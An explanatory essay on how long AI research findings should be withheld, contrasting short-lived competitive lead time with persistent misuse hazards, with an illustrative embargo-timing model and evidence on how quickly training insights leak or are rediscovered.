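# How Long to Withhold AI Research Findings: Short-Lived Lead Time and Persistent Misuse Harm

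## Why are AI findings withheld, and why does time matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have a strong tradition of publishing openly, and many leading conferences press them to release code and data along with their papers. Some findings still stay private for months or years. People usually withhold a finding because it would speed up a competitor or help someone do harm on purpose.

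Those reasons change differently over time. Competitors tend to make the same discovery before long, and withholding it then no longer protects a lead over them. Someone who wants to do harm may be unable to make the discovery alone, and may find it more useful in five years, when equipment is cheaper and software is better. So the right delay depends a good deal on the reason for it.

A method that cuts the cost of training an AI model is a plain case of a finding that helps competitors. It is a training insight, meaning a technique or piece of know-how that makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build or run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.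 At that pace, a method that halves the cost of training is worth roughly eight months of the field's ordinary progress. Their example of what such methods can do is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. (DeepSeek's own figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run and leaves out the research that came before it.)

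The finder of such a method has a lead time, the period during which it has an insight that rivals lack. Lead time ends when the insight leaks or when another party finds it independently, which is called rediscovery. An insight can also lose its value when something better comes along. Its shelf life is how long it stays differentially valuable before it is leaked, rediscovered or superseded. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put shelf life at anywhere from weeks to years. Parity is the point at which a named rival can do what the withheld insight made possible, by whatever route.

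A misuse-enabling result is a finding that would help someone cause harm on purpose. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes a well-known example. Researchers took a model that designs drug molecules and normally penalises those it predicts to be toxic, and reversed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with a higher predicted toxicity. The researchers published the result as a warning, without the operational detail. The experiment showed how easily the model could be redirected, but nobody synthesised any of the molecules, so it did not establish whether the new ones would be as poisonous as predicted.

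If a second team repeated that experiment tomorrow, the result would be just as dangerous. Most people can't make a working poison because they lack complementary inputs, the other things needed to use a finding, such as computing power, materials or skill. A delay in publication should be judged by how quickly those inputs become easier to get.

### Information hazards

Both worries concern what Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, called information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The paper catalogues possible harms but doesn't estimate how common they are or whether they outweigh the benefits of knowledge.

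Three of the hazards in Bostrom's catalogue matter for timing. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by obtaining information, and a firm's loss of intellectual property is a special case. An enemy hazard is the same risk with an enemy instead of a competitor. A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field creates capabilities with bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context". His examples include technologies that are prone to abuse by a wide range of individuals, groups or states.

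Because competitiveness hazards and development hazards are defined differently, they last for different lengths of time, although Bostrom did not spell this out in these terms. A competitiveness hazard involves a particular rival, so it ends when that rival catches up. A development hazard lasts as long as there is someone who could misuse the information and could not otherwise get it.

Bostrom uses military research to illustrate how leads change over time. A leading country may accept that its discoveries will leak and rely on a steady stream of new ones to stay a few steps ahead. But leaks may increase as the gap widens. If no country can keep a secret more than about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level, faster research advances both sides without widening the lead. And if weapons eventually reach a level where further improvement is very hard, everyone catches up and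 the leader's advantage disappears. Whether AI research works this way is an empirical question, but the argument gives reason to doubt that more secrecy always produces a proportionately larger lead.

He also described the attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a potent idea raises the risk, even when the idea is already public. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm, and highlighting one shortens the search. This complicates any delay, because visibly trying to hide something can also draw attention to it.

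### Idea, method and artefact

The parts of a finding can be released separately. The idea is the knowledge that something works and roughly how. The detailed method gives the steps for doing it. The artefact is what the researchers built, which may be code, data, or model weights (the learned parameters of a trained model). Bostrom's typology separates idea hazards from data hazards, and he noted that merely showing that something is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try it and succeed.

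Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) describes a case in which parts of the research were released at different times. Researchers used AI protein-design tools to generate altered versions of dangerous proteins such as the poison ricin. In computer tests, the altered versions got past the screening systems that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch hazardous orders. The project began in secret in late 2023. The team worked with outside partners for ten months on testing methods and patches, and made nothing public until the patches were in wide use. The journal *Science* published the paper in October 2025, so the idea stayed private for about two years.

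Anyone who wants the sensitive data and code must still apply to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, where an expert committee reviews the applicant's identity, affiliation and purpose. The rules allow for declassification "when risks subside" but set no date. Microsoft gave the nonprofit an endowment to run the arrangement in perpetuity, which suggests that Microsoft was prepared for the restrictions to last a long time.

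The idea behind a training insight is often both its most valuable part and the hardest to contain. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. An insight can also be small enough to leak in conversation. Experts at the RAND workshop thought that the transformer's attention mechanism, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A laboratory that publishes the idea but keeps its code private has probably given away most of its lead.

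When a result could enable misuse, the idea is often harmless and the danger lies in the details. The Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, researchers and other groups, gives the example of training code. A version that runs on a single processor is much less open to abuse than one that scales easily to hundreds. But the idea can also be the more dangerous part. A survey of writing on information hazards by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, quotes the argument that seeing how something could be misused in principle may be harder than any step that follows. In such a case, releasing the idea first and the artefact last would release the more dangerous part first.

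### A publication cannot be recalled

A laboratory that withholds a finding can still publish it later, but it cannot make a published finding secret again. According to one comment in Nonlinear's survey, this irreversibility "warrants further caution in cases of uncertainty". Economists call the advantage of waiting option value, which is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known.

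Some forms of release are easier to reverse than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of AI release decisions, assigns a separate penalty to downloadable weights because nobody can recall the copies. A developer that instead hosts the model on its own computers and gives people remote access can monitor users and withdraw their access, but it cannot take back what they have already learned.

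Biology offers an example of findings that became easier to misuse after publication. Bostrom observed that the genomes of Ebola, Marburg, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were all in the public domain, while machines for synthesising DNA were becoming better and more widely available. This increased the number of people who might be able to use the sequences, when the scientists who had published them could no longer withdraw them.

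Secrecy also lasts only as long as everyone who knows the secret keeps it. The 2018 article *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* points out that a single well-meaning scientist can release a hazard permanently. Each rediscovery adds another person or group who might publish, so someone else's decision can remove the option to wait.

Withholding risky findings has drawbacks that accumulate over time, so the asymmetry between short-lived lead time and persistent misuse harm does not justify never publishing them. The Partnership on AI notes that unpublished work misses the peer review that would catch its errors, and that other researchers cannot use it to develop protections. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) recommends asking how much a piece of information would help good actors as well as bad ones, and disclosing it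 in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

### "How long?" is a separate question from "whether?"

Public arguments about withholding AI findings tend to focus on whether to withhold them at all. When OpenAI delayed releasing the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, supporters and critics mostly disputed whether it should have held anything back. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) proposed splitting the decision into what to release, when, and to whom. A laboratory can settle one of these questions without settling the others.

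Whether to withhold a finding depends on what it would do if published now, while how long to withhold it depends on what will change and how fast. Two findings could do the same damage today but need different embargoes. For one, a defence will be ready in three months. The other has no defence in prospect, and the equipment needed to exploit it gets cheaper every year. Both should be withheld now, but the same embargo length would be too long for the first or too short for the second.

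The Partnership on AI lists several ways to handle timing. A fixed-term embargo delays publication until a date set in advance. A condition-triggered embargo ends when a stated event occurs, such as the deployment of a defence or news that another group is about to publish. Staged disclosure releases parts of a finding at different times, or to different audiences in turn. The organisation acknowledges that these strategies often cannot prevent harmful use permanently, but can give people time to prepare. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) would require a committee that restricts a piece of research to record the threat, its likelihood and scale, the possible mitigations, the level of disclosure and, as a separate item, a date or condition for reviewing the restriction.

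One finding can carry both hazards, which makes it even more useful to decide separately how long each one justifies withholding it. Consider an elicitation technique that needs few resources and gets a model to show abilities it has but does not display by default. Rivals would want it to improve their products, and it could also let a small group get dangerous help from a model that anyone can download. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques applied after training because people can use them without the resources to train their own model. Once rivals have the technique, the commercial reason to withhold it is gone. The misuse reason may also be weaker if the rivals have published the technique, but it is unchanged if they have kept it secret.

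Mixed motives also invite abuse. The Partnership on AI and Whittlestone and Ovadya both warn that a company could cite social responsibility when it is really protecting its intellectual property. Asking how long the company plans to withhold its findings is a modest check on this. A company that says it fears misuse should be able to say what it expects to have changed by the time it publishes. If the only change it expects is that competitors will have caught up, that suggests it is protecting its lead rather than preventing misuse.

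### Who gains from the delay

Lead time is worth money to the firm that has it. A society might instead want more time before anyone has a dangerous capability, so that institutions and defences can catch up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how authorities could check compliance with limits on AI research, including by reviewing results before publication. It cites American precedents from the 1950s, when Congress made nuclear weapons design information secret by default and let the government block the publication of some patent applications. A laboratory that keeps its methods private while it develops ever stronger models has a lead, but this may not give society more time, because the first dangerous model may arrive no later than it otherwise would.

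Withholding a system also delays some groups longer than others. In Commey's model, each restricted group finds a substitute at its own constant yearly rate λ (lambda), so the chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). The baseline rates, which are illustrative assumptions rather than measurements, are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders spread across many organisations. At these rates, 39 per cent of sophisticated adversaries and 50 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute after one year, and 6 and 12 per cent after three years. Opportunists with few resources may have a rate close to zero, in which case nearly all of them would still lack one at either date. On these numbers, a long embargo soon stops slowing the strongest adversaries, but it delays defenders for longer and continues to hold back opportunists.

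People disagree about whether slowing rivals is good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the question of whether to spread or control general improvements in AI "highly contested" and don't take a side. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) reports the case for openness, which is that restriction concentrates power and that broad access may speed up the discovery of countermeasures. It replies that for biological risks in particular, the balance may favour the attacker. The effect of revealing who is ahead also depends on the size of the lead. In the game-theoretic analysis *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close may cut corners on safety to win.

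## How does the best release date depend on whether the hazard shrinks or grows?

Each month of secrecy prevents some harm but also has drawbacks. When the hazard is shrinking, it works to withhold a finding while the harm prevented outweighs the drawbacks, and to publish when the two become equal. When the hazard is growing, the month in which they become equal can be the worst time to publish.

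A small model shows why. The model and its numbers illustrate how the best release date changes with the circumstances, but they don't estimate how long any real embargo should last.

### Building the model

Let *h*(*t*) be the harm that secrecy prevents in month *t*. This harm would come from people who could use the finding but could not have produced it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability a "Goldilocks zone", because more capable people would make the discovery anyway and less capable people couldn't apply it. So *h* falls as rivals catch up, and rises as cheaper tools allow more people to use the finding.

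Let *c*(*t*) be the loss from secrecy in month *t*. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) lists lost follow-on research and lost reputation among the drawbacks of delay. Defenders also lose time they could have spent preparing.

Finally, let *S*(*t*) be the chance that nobody else has published the finding by month *t*. Once someone has, the embargo prevents nothing and costs nothing. Compared with publishing at once, withholding until month *T* is therefore worth

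*W*(*T*) = ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) [*h*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] d*t*.

The integral adds up the net gain from each month, weighted by the probability that the finding is still secret. Its slope at *T* is *S*(*T*)[*h*(*T*) − *c*(*T*)], which is the gain from waiting slightly longer. Because *S* is positive, waiting helps when *h* is above *c* and hurts when *h* is below it. *W* therefore has a peak where *h* falls below *c* and a trough where *h* rises above it.

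### A hazard that shrinks

Suppose *h* starts at 10 units of harm a month and halves every 6 months, while *c* stays at 3. This could describe a training insight that rivals are privately rediscovering or replacing with something better. The best release date is when *h* equals *c*. Solving 10 × 2^(−*t*/6) = 3 gives *t* = 6 × log₂(10/3), or about 10.4 months. If *h* halves every 3 months instead, the best date is about 5.2 months.

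In general, the best date is the half-life multiplied by log₂(starting harm / cost). Doubling the half-life therefore doubles the best embargo length, while doubling the starting harm adds only one half-life, which is 6 months in this example. A laboratory unsure how long to wait may learn more from studying how fast its insight is losing value than from arguing about how valuable it is today.

The chance that someone else will rediscover and publish the finding makes an embargo less valuable but doesn't change the best release date. Waiting 10.4 months is worth about 29 units if nobody else ever publishes, and about 21 if there is a 50% chance every 6 months that someone else will. The best date is 10.4 months in both cases because publication by someone else ends the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy together, so the risk of it doesn't affect whether another month is worthwhile if the finding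 is still secret.

### A hazard that grows

Now suppose that *h* starts at 1 and doubles every 12 months, as it might for a misuse-enabling result whose complementary inputs are getting cheaper. The loss from secrecy is still 3. *h* reaches that level after 12 × log₂(3) months, or about 19. A laboratory that published then would have withheld the result through all the months when secrecy did more harm than it prevented, and would release it just as withholding became worthwhile.

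The table shows the value of an embargo, *W*(*T*), in both examples if nobody else ever publishes.

| Months withheld | Hazard halves every 6 months | Hazard doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | −11 |
| 12 | 29 | −19 |
| 18 | 22 | −22 |
| 24 | 9 | −20 |
| 36 | −23 | 13 |
| 48 | −58 | 116 |

If the hazard shrinks, missing the best date by a month or two makes very little difference, though an embargo longer than about 28 months is worse than none. If the hazard grows, a compromise can be worse than either extreme. For example, a committee divided between publishing at once and waiting four years might settle on 18 months, which is close to the worst date available. With a growing hazard, an embargo is better than immediate publication only if it lasts longer than about 33 months.

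Rediscovery can decide that choice, because the costs come early and the benefits arrive only if the secret lasts. Suppose others rediscover and publish the finding at a constant monthly rate *m*, so that *S*(*t*) = e^(−*mt*), and let *g* be the hazard's growth rate, ln 2/12, or about 0.058 a month. If the laboratory never publishes, the expected cost of secrecy is 3/*m*. As long as *m* is above *g*, the expected harm prevented is 1/(*m* − *g*). Holding on wins if

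1/(*m* − *g*) > 3/*m*, which simplifies to *m* < 1.5*g*.

That corresponds to a rediscovery half-life of more than 8 months. If *m* is no higher than *g*, continuing to withhold the finding is also better, because the expected harm prevented then grows without limit.

The 8-month threshold is too low because no real hazard doubles forever. If the hazard levelled off at 8 after three doublings, the rediscovery half-life would have to be nearly 12 months. Even when withholding is worthwhile on average, it usually fails. With a half-life of 12 months, the secret has only about a 15 per cent chance of lasting the 33 months needed for the benefits of delay to outweigh the burden on the laboratory. Otherwise, someone else publishes too early. The case for withholding therefore depends on the few occasions when the secret lasts and the delay prevents a great deal of harm.

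If *h* starts above *c*, secrecy is worthwhile from the first month and becomes more so over time, whatever the rediscovery rate, so the model has no publication date.

### What a defence changes

A defence can supply the missing release date by lowering *h*. Suppose the hazard starts at 4, above the cost of 3, and doubles every year, reaching about 11 by month 18. If a defence then cuts it to 1 and keeps it there, the cost of further secrecy exceeds the harm it prevents, so the laboratory should publish in month 18.

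The defence has to keep working, because if the hazard falls to 1 but then starts doubling again, the laboratory must again choose between publishing now and continuing to withhold the findings. Publication can't be undone, so a brief fall in the hazard below the loss from secrecy is a poor reason to publish.

Publishing at once can be better than waiting for a defence, even one that is due soon. In the example where the hazard starts at 1, waiting for a defence due in 36 months is worth 13 units if nobody else publishes, but waiting for one due in 24 months is worth −20, because the earlier defence leaves less future harm for the delay to prevent. This assumes that the defence will arrive on the same date whether or not the laboratory waits. If defenders need the finding to build the defence, the laboratory has to give it to them first, as Microsoft did when it worked privately with partners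 to patch DNA-synthesis screening.

It can also be hard to tell when *h* has dropped. The release of a patch doesn't mean it has if people haven't installed the patch yet. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected firms early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws. It cites earlier research in which attacks became more frequent in the short run after a disclosure and after a patch release. But firms that fix flaws before attackers find them produce the kind of lasting drop in *h* that the model requires.

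Some hazards may never shrink. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a researcher who showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He knew of no simple and fully effective remedy short of replacing the whole master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to fix than software flaws on average, because it often exploits useful social habits, such as recognising a colleague by voice. An embargo that waits for a defence against that kind of misuse could last indefinitely.

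### Published models of disclosure timing

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a similar problem in computer security, in which a public body decides how long a software company may keep a flaw secret while it prepares a patch. The company tends to patch more slowly than is best for society, so the public body shortens the protected period to speed it up. The length of the embargo therefore partly determines when the defence arrives. The illustrative model assumes a fixed date for the defence, so it leaves out this reason for setting a shorter deadline.

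*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to the release of an AI model that can both fix and exploit software flaws. Defenders get the new model immediately, while attackers use the previous generation until the public release. Each side attempts one step per week. Defenders must detect a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Attackers need only detect the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. The laboratory pays a fixed cost for each week it delays the public release.

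For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks with two flaws to fix and 12 weeks with one. This resembles the case of the shrinking hazard because the extra protection from one more week eventually falls below the constant harm from waiting, which determines the best release date.

The 168-day estimate is fragile. Landolt and colleagues found that the best window lay between the extremes only for a certain range of delay costs, and they chose a value inside that range because they had no public data on the true cost. They took the success rates for each step from five simulated experts, all running on the same language model. Some head start was best in 80 to 95 per cent of their simulations for each of the four model transitions they tested. This supports having a head start much more strongly than it supports 168 days, and they say that the calibration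 does not yield a precise duration. They also left out competition between laboratories.

Commey likewise searched for the best length of a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before its weights become public. The best window was 1.72 years under the baseline assumptions. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation. For some combinations of heavy opportunistic misuse and fast-moving adversaries, the best window was either a few days or close to the two-year limit.

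That pair of extremes resembles the choice that a growing hazard creates, but the choice matters much less here. Both windows beat immediate release by less than 0.01 of the model's welfare units, whereas the median gap between the best and second-best policies across a wide range of assumptions was 0.227. Commey used constant rates, so the pattern is not evidence that real hazards grow.

*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) comes closer to the rediscovery threshold. In its model, disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can search cheaply for flaws unknown to the software's maker. When searching is expensive, disclosure can cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened. Cheap search has much the same effect as a high *m* in the growing example, because in both cases secrecy is unlikely to keep the knowledge from attackers for long.

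### Testing the assumptions

In the illustrative model, anyone who rediscovers the finding publishes it, but an intelligence service or a criminal group would probably keep it quiet. If the laboratory is worried about such groups, secrecy stops helping once they make the discovery, yet it continues to hold back science and defence. The best date is then when *S* × *h* equals *c*, where *S* is now the chance that the adversary still lacks the finding. In the shrinking example, the best date moves from 10.4 months to 5.2 if the adversary has an even chance of finding it every 6 months. In the growing example, the rediscovery half-life has to exceed 12 months instead of 8.

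Commey reaches a similar conclusion about defender-first windows. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a yearly rate μ, and adversaries obtain a substitute at a yearly rate λ. The chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries do, and before a window of τ years closes, is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, a one-year window and an endless one both succeed about 11 per cent of the time. Extending the window beyond a year achieves almost nothing because the adversaries have usually won by then. If a head start is the only benefit of delay, and delay also does some harm, the best window shrinks towards zero as λ rises.

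The model also assumes that a single finder decides when to release, but several groups may be working on the same problem. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) considers ethical and malicious hackers racing to find a flaw first. If each has a constant and independent discovery rate, the rates add. For example, if each of ten teams has an even chance of success within 80 months, their combined half-life is only 8 months. A laboratory that looks only at its best-known rival will therefore overestimate how long its secret is likely to last.

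Shevlane and Dafoe object to counting some of these teams, because if each laboratory publishes because it expects others to, the expectation is self-fulfilling. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" and to ignore the chance that their peers will publish. This doesn't change the decision in the example where the hazard shrinks, but it can reverse it where the hazard grows. Suppose the rediscovery half-life is 6 months and peers account for half of the rate. Without them the half-life is 12 months, which is above the 8-month threshold, so the better choice changes from publishing now to withholding. Their question is the right one for a conference or a group of laboratories setting a common rule. A laboratory acting alone still has to consider peers who may not follow the rule, because withholding its own findings prevents little harm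 once they publish.

Discovery rates are also unlikely to be constant. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) describes a dilemma in which researchers know that adversaries will need at least nine months to find a flaw, but not when or whether adversaries will find it after that. Adding a nine-month guarantee of secrecy to the example with the growing hazard only reduces the half-life needed afterward from 8 months to about 7.4, because the guarantee covers months in which secrecy does more harm than it prevents.

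Later changes in the rate matter much more. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models discoveries as becoming rarer over time according to a power law, so some flaws stay hidden for a very long time. Differences in difficulty between findings can have a similar effect, because the easy ones are discovered first. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which timed duplicate reports of flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, suggests that flaws are easier to find in development versions than in stable releases. A finding that has stayed secret through its early months may therefore be less likely to be rediscovered soon than a constant rate implies, which favours withholding it for longer.

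AI could instead raise the rediscovery rate over time. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models AI as multiplying the rate at which people find software flaws, by a factor that can change over time. Suppose that in the example with a growing hazard, the rediscovery rate doubles every 12 months, as the hazard does. Withholding is then the better choice only if the initial rate, had it stayed constant, would have given a half-life of at least about four years. This is a serious problem for long embargoes, because the progress that makes a finding more dangerous may also make it easier to rediscover.

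Subtracting *c* from *h* requires measuring harm and cost on one scale, which is hard to justify. The victims of an attack bear the harm, while researchers lose credit and the public loses the benefits of new science. Shevlane and Dafoe limit their framework to security and leave others to weigh economic growth and scientific progress. Still, the best release date depends on *c*. In the example where the hazard shrinks, halving *c* from 3 to 1.5 extends the embargo by 6 months.

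A developer's preferred release date may also differ from society's because, as Commey notes, the developer may bear only part of the harm from misuse while earning revenue from controlled access. In the shrinking example, a developer that counted only half the harm would publish after about 4.4 months, 6 months too early. If revenue from secrecy offset half the cost of withholding, it would publish 6 months too late. The two errors would not necessarily cancel out.

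People also disagree about how much to discount the future. Discounting reduces later harms and costs by the same proportion, so in *W*(*T*) it acts like a higher rediscovery rate. It doesn't change the best release date when the hazard is shrinking, but it weakens the case for withholding when the hazard is growing. At Commey's baseline discount rate of 0.35 a year, the rediscovery half-life needed in the growing-hazard example rises from 8 months to about 12. The model omits what the laboratory might learn while it waits, which would usually favour waiting.

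## How long does a withheld training insight keep its value?

The best embargo length for a shrinking hazard is proportional to the hazard's half-life. The 6-month half-life in the earlier example was an assumption. Nobody has measured the real figure directly, because laboratories seldom announce when they found a method, and rivals that find the same method have little reason to announce it either. The indirect evidence suggests that a lead lasts a few months once rivals have seen from a product what is possible, and perhaps a year or more if nothing visible reveals the method. A few insights may last much longer.

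### Supersession and rediscovery

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat supersession and rediscovery as separate dimensions of shelf life. The distinction matters because publishing a technique gives rivals almost nothing once something better has replaced it, but if only one rival has rediscovered it, publishing would still help all the others.

General progress doesn't by itself make a withheld insight obsolete. Suppose a laboratory secretly halves its training costs, and public methods later halve its rivals' costs. If the laboratory can combine the public methods with its secret one, its training will still cost half as much as its rivals'. It loses that lead only when a public method does the same job as the secret one.

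*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) studied how often a new method beats the existing record. The data cover 10,439 algorithms on 385 AI tasks and eight other fields, from superconductors to Formula 1. In every field, records came in bursts with long gaps between them, and the longer a record had stood, the longer it was likely to remain. The paper's mathematical model implies that a record that has survived 100 attempts has about an even chance of surviving 100 more, and a one-in-ten chance of surviving 900 more.

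They counted attempts rather than months, so a field that runs twice as many experiments would make the same number of attempts in half the time. A record also usually combines several insights. But if insights behave at all like records, most lose their value quickly and a few keep it for a very long time, so the average is a poor guide to how long any particular insight will keep its value.

### How a lead ends

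According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, four properties affect how easily an insight leaks. The first is size. A researcher can explain a prompt format in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code. The second is access, since everyone who needs the insight for their work could reveal it. The third is the medium, because a thief has to get into the network to copy code but needs only a conversation to learn what a researcher remembers. The fourth is observability. Some training tricks leave no trace in the finished model, while others are obvious to anyone who uses it. A fifth property, transferability, affects how much rivals want the insight, because a technique that works across many kinds of model is more useful to them than a niche one.

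Rivals can end a lead without any leak by making the discovery themselves. Academics did this with public-key cryptography a few years after GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, had secretly found it. Rivals can also hire people who know the method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated getting secrets through people, such as by careless talk or recruited insiders, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Rivals can also steal code, documents or model weights. Stolen weights give them the model and can reveal some of the methods behind it.

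A product can also reveal the method behind it. Outsiders can sometimes infer part of a model's design from its benchmark results, outputs and response time. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training their own model on the outputs of another. If that brings them close to parity, the original developer's training method is worth less as a secret, even though they haven't learned what it is.

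Older industries provide a rough baseline. *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, reports a survey of 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through suppliers, customers, patent applications, reverse engineering, staff who changed jobs and informal contacts between engineers.

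Mansfield measured when information reached rivals, which happens before they catch up, because a firm that understands a process may still need years to build the factory. An AI rival that already has the chips can use what it learns much sooner. But rivals can't take apart a hosted model the way an engineer takes apart a machine, which may slow the spread of information.

### From o1 to public reasoning models

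We can roughly date one important insight behind OpenAI's o1. The company used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which greatly improved its performance in some areas. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders trace the work to at least November 2023, when it was known as Q*. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, and the method it used to train it. In the same week, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, described similar training for its Kimi k1.5 model.

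The insight therefore stayed out of the public literature for at least 14 months, but only about four of those came after the release of o1. For the first ten months, rivals had no product to study. They then learned from the release that the approach worked and was worth a large investment, so they faced much less uncertainty than OpenAI had. The case can't show how long rediscovery would have taken without that clue, and some rivals may already have been working on the idea.

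Laboratories may also misjudge their own lead. Buck and Anders report hearing that OpenAI had wrongly assumed other companies already knew about this kind of training. That mistake could lead a laboratory to publish too early, and overlooking a rival's progress could lead it to withhold a finding that is no longer worth keeping secret.

### The lag behind closed models

A broader measure is how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed ones. Developers of closed models withhold the weights and usually the training methods, so this delay gives some indication of how long a lead lasts.

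Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by four months since January. For each day, they found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model, using an index that combines many benchmarks. This test is lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. When they required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

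How far open models lag behind closed ones varies with the skill. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

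Estimates from late 2026 vary more widely. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months, after the United States tightened its rules on renting out chips in Asia and American developers strengthened their defences against distillation. Neither change would make a secret training method harder to discover. If the lag grows for these reasons, the increase will reflect access to chips and to rivals' outputs more than how long insights keep their value.

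### Why the lag is an imperfect measure

A developer can know every important method and still be behind because it has less computing power. In that case, its lag overstates how long the methods stayed secret.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Buck and Anders note that open-weight developers probably relied on it substantially, so the difference in capability understates how far behind their algorithms are. Epoch AI's data show how hard it is to separate these influences. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI's GPT-5, and scored 148 on the index to GPT-5's 150, a difference well within the margin of error. Yet its estimated training compute was about an eleventh of GPT-5's. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, a reduction that large represents more than two years of ordinary progress. Moonshot may have had better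 methods than OpenAI had used, distilled other models or tuned Kimi to the benchmarks. The estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch marks as speculative, may also be wrong.

Benchmarks add further uncertainty. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and *How far behind are open models* found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host the open models for private testing and run them badly. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, an article in The Decoder, reports that a joint British and American evaluation found Kimi K3 well behind on the hardest parts of developing software exploits. The article suggests distillation as a possible explanation.

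The comparison may also leave out the best closed models. Yeni Şafak's *Models seen as too powerful to release* relays an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models that many employees consider too powerful to release safely. Insiders were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, according to the report. An open model can match every model on the market while its developer remains far behind what the leading laboratories have built. A lag measured from release omits the time a method spent in private use, as the history of o1 shows.

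For these reasons, a four-month lag is better evidence of how soon the public gets an ability than of how soon rivals learn a method. The errors run in both directions, so correcting the published figure by simply adding a few months would be a mistake.

### How much do developers' own methods contribute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of better methods from that of computing power. They assembled data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each one they had a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and an estimate of training compute based on the size of the model and the amount of training text. They then fitted the equation

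ln(*y*/(1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε.

Here *y* is the score corrected for guessing, and *c* is training compute. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On the right, δ represents progress shared by all models released in the same period, ν represents the developer's own efficiency, and ε is the remainder specific to the model. The estimate of β₁ was 0.79, so ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

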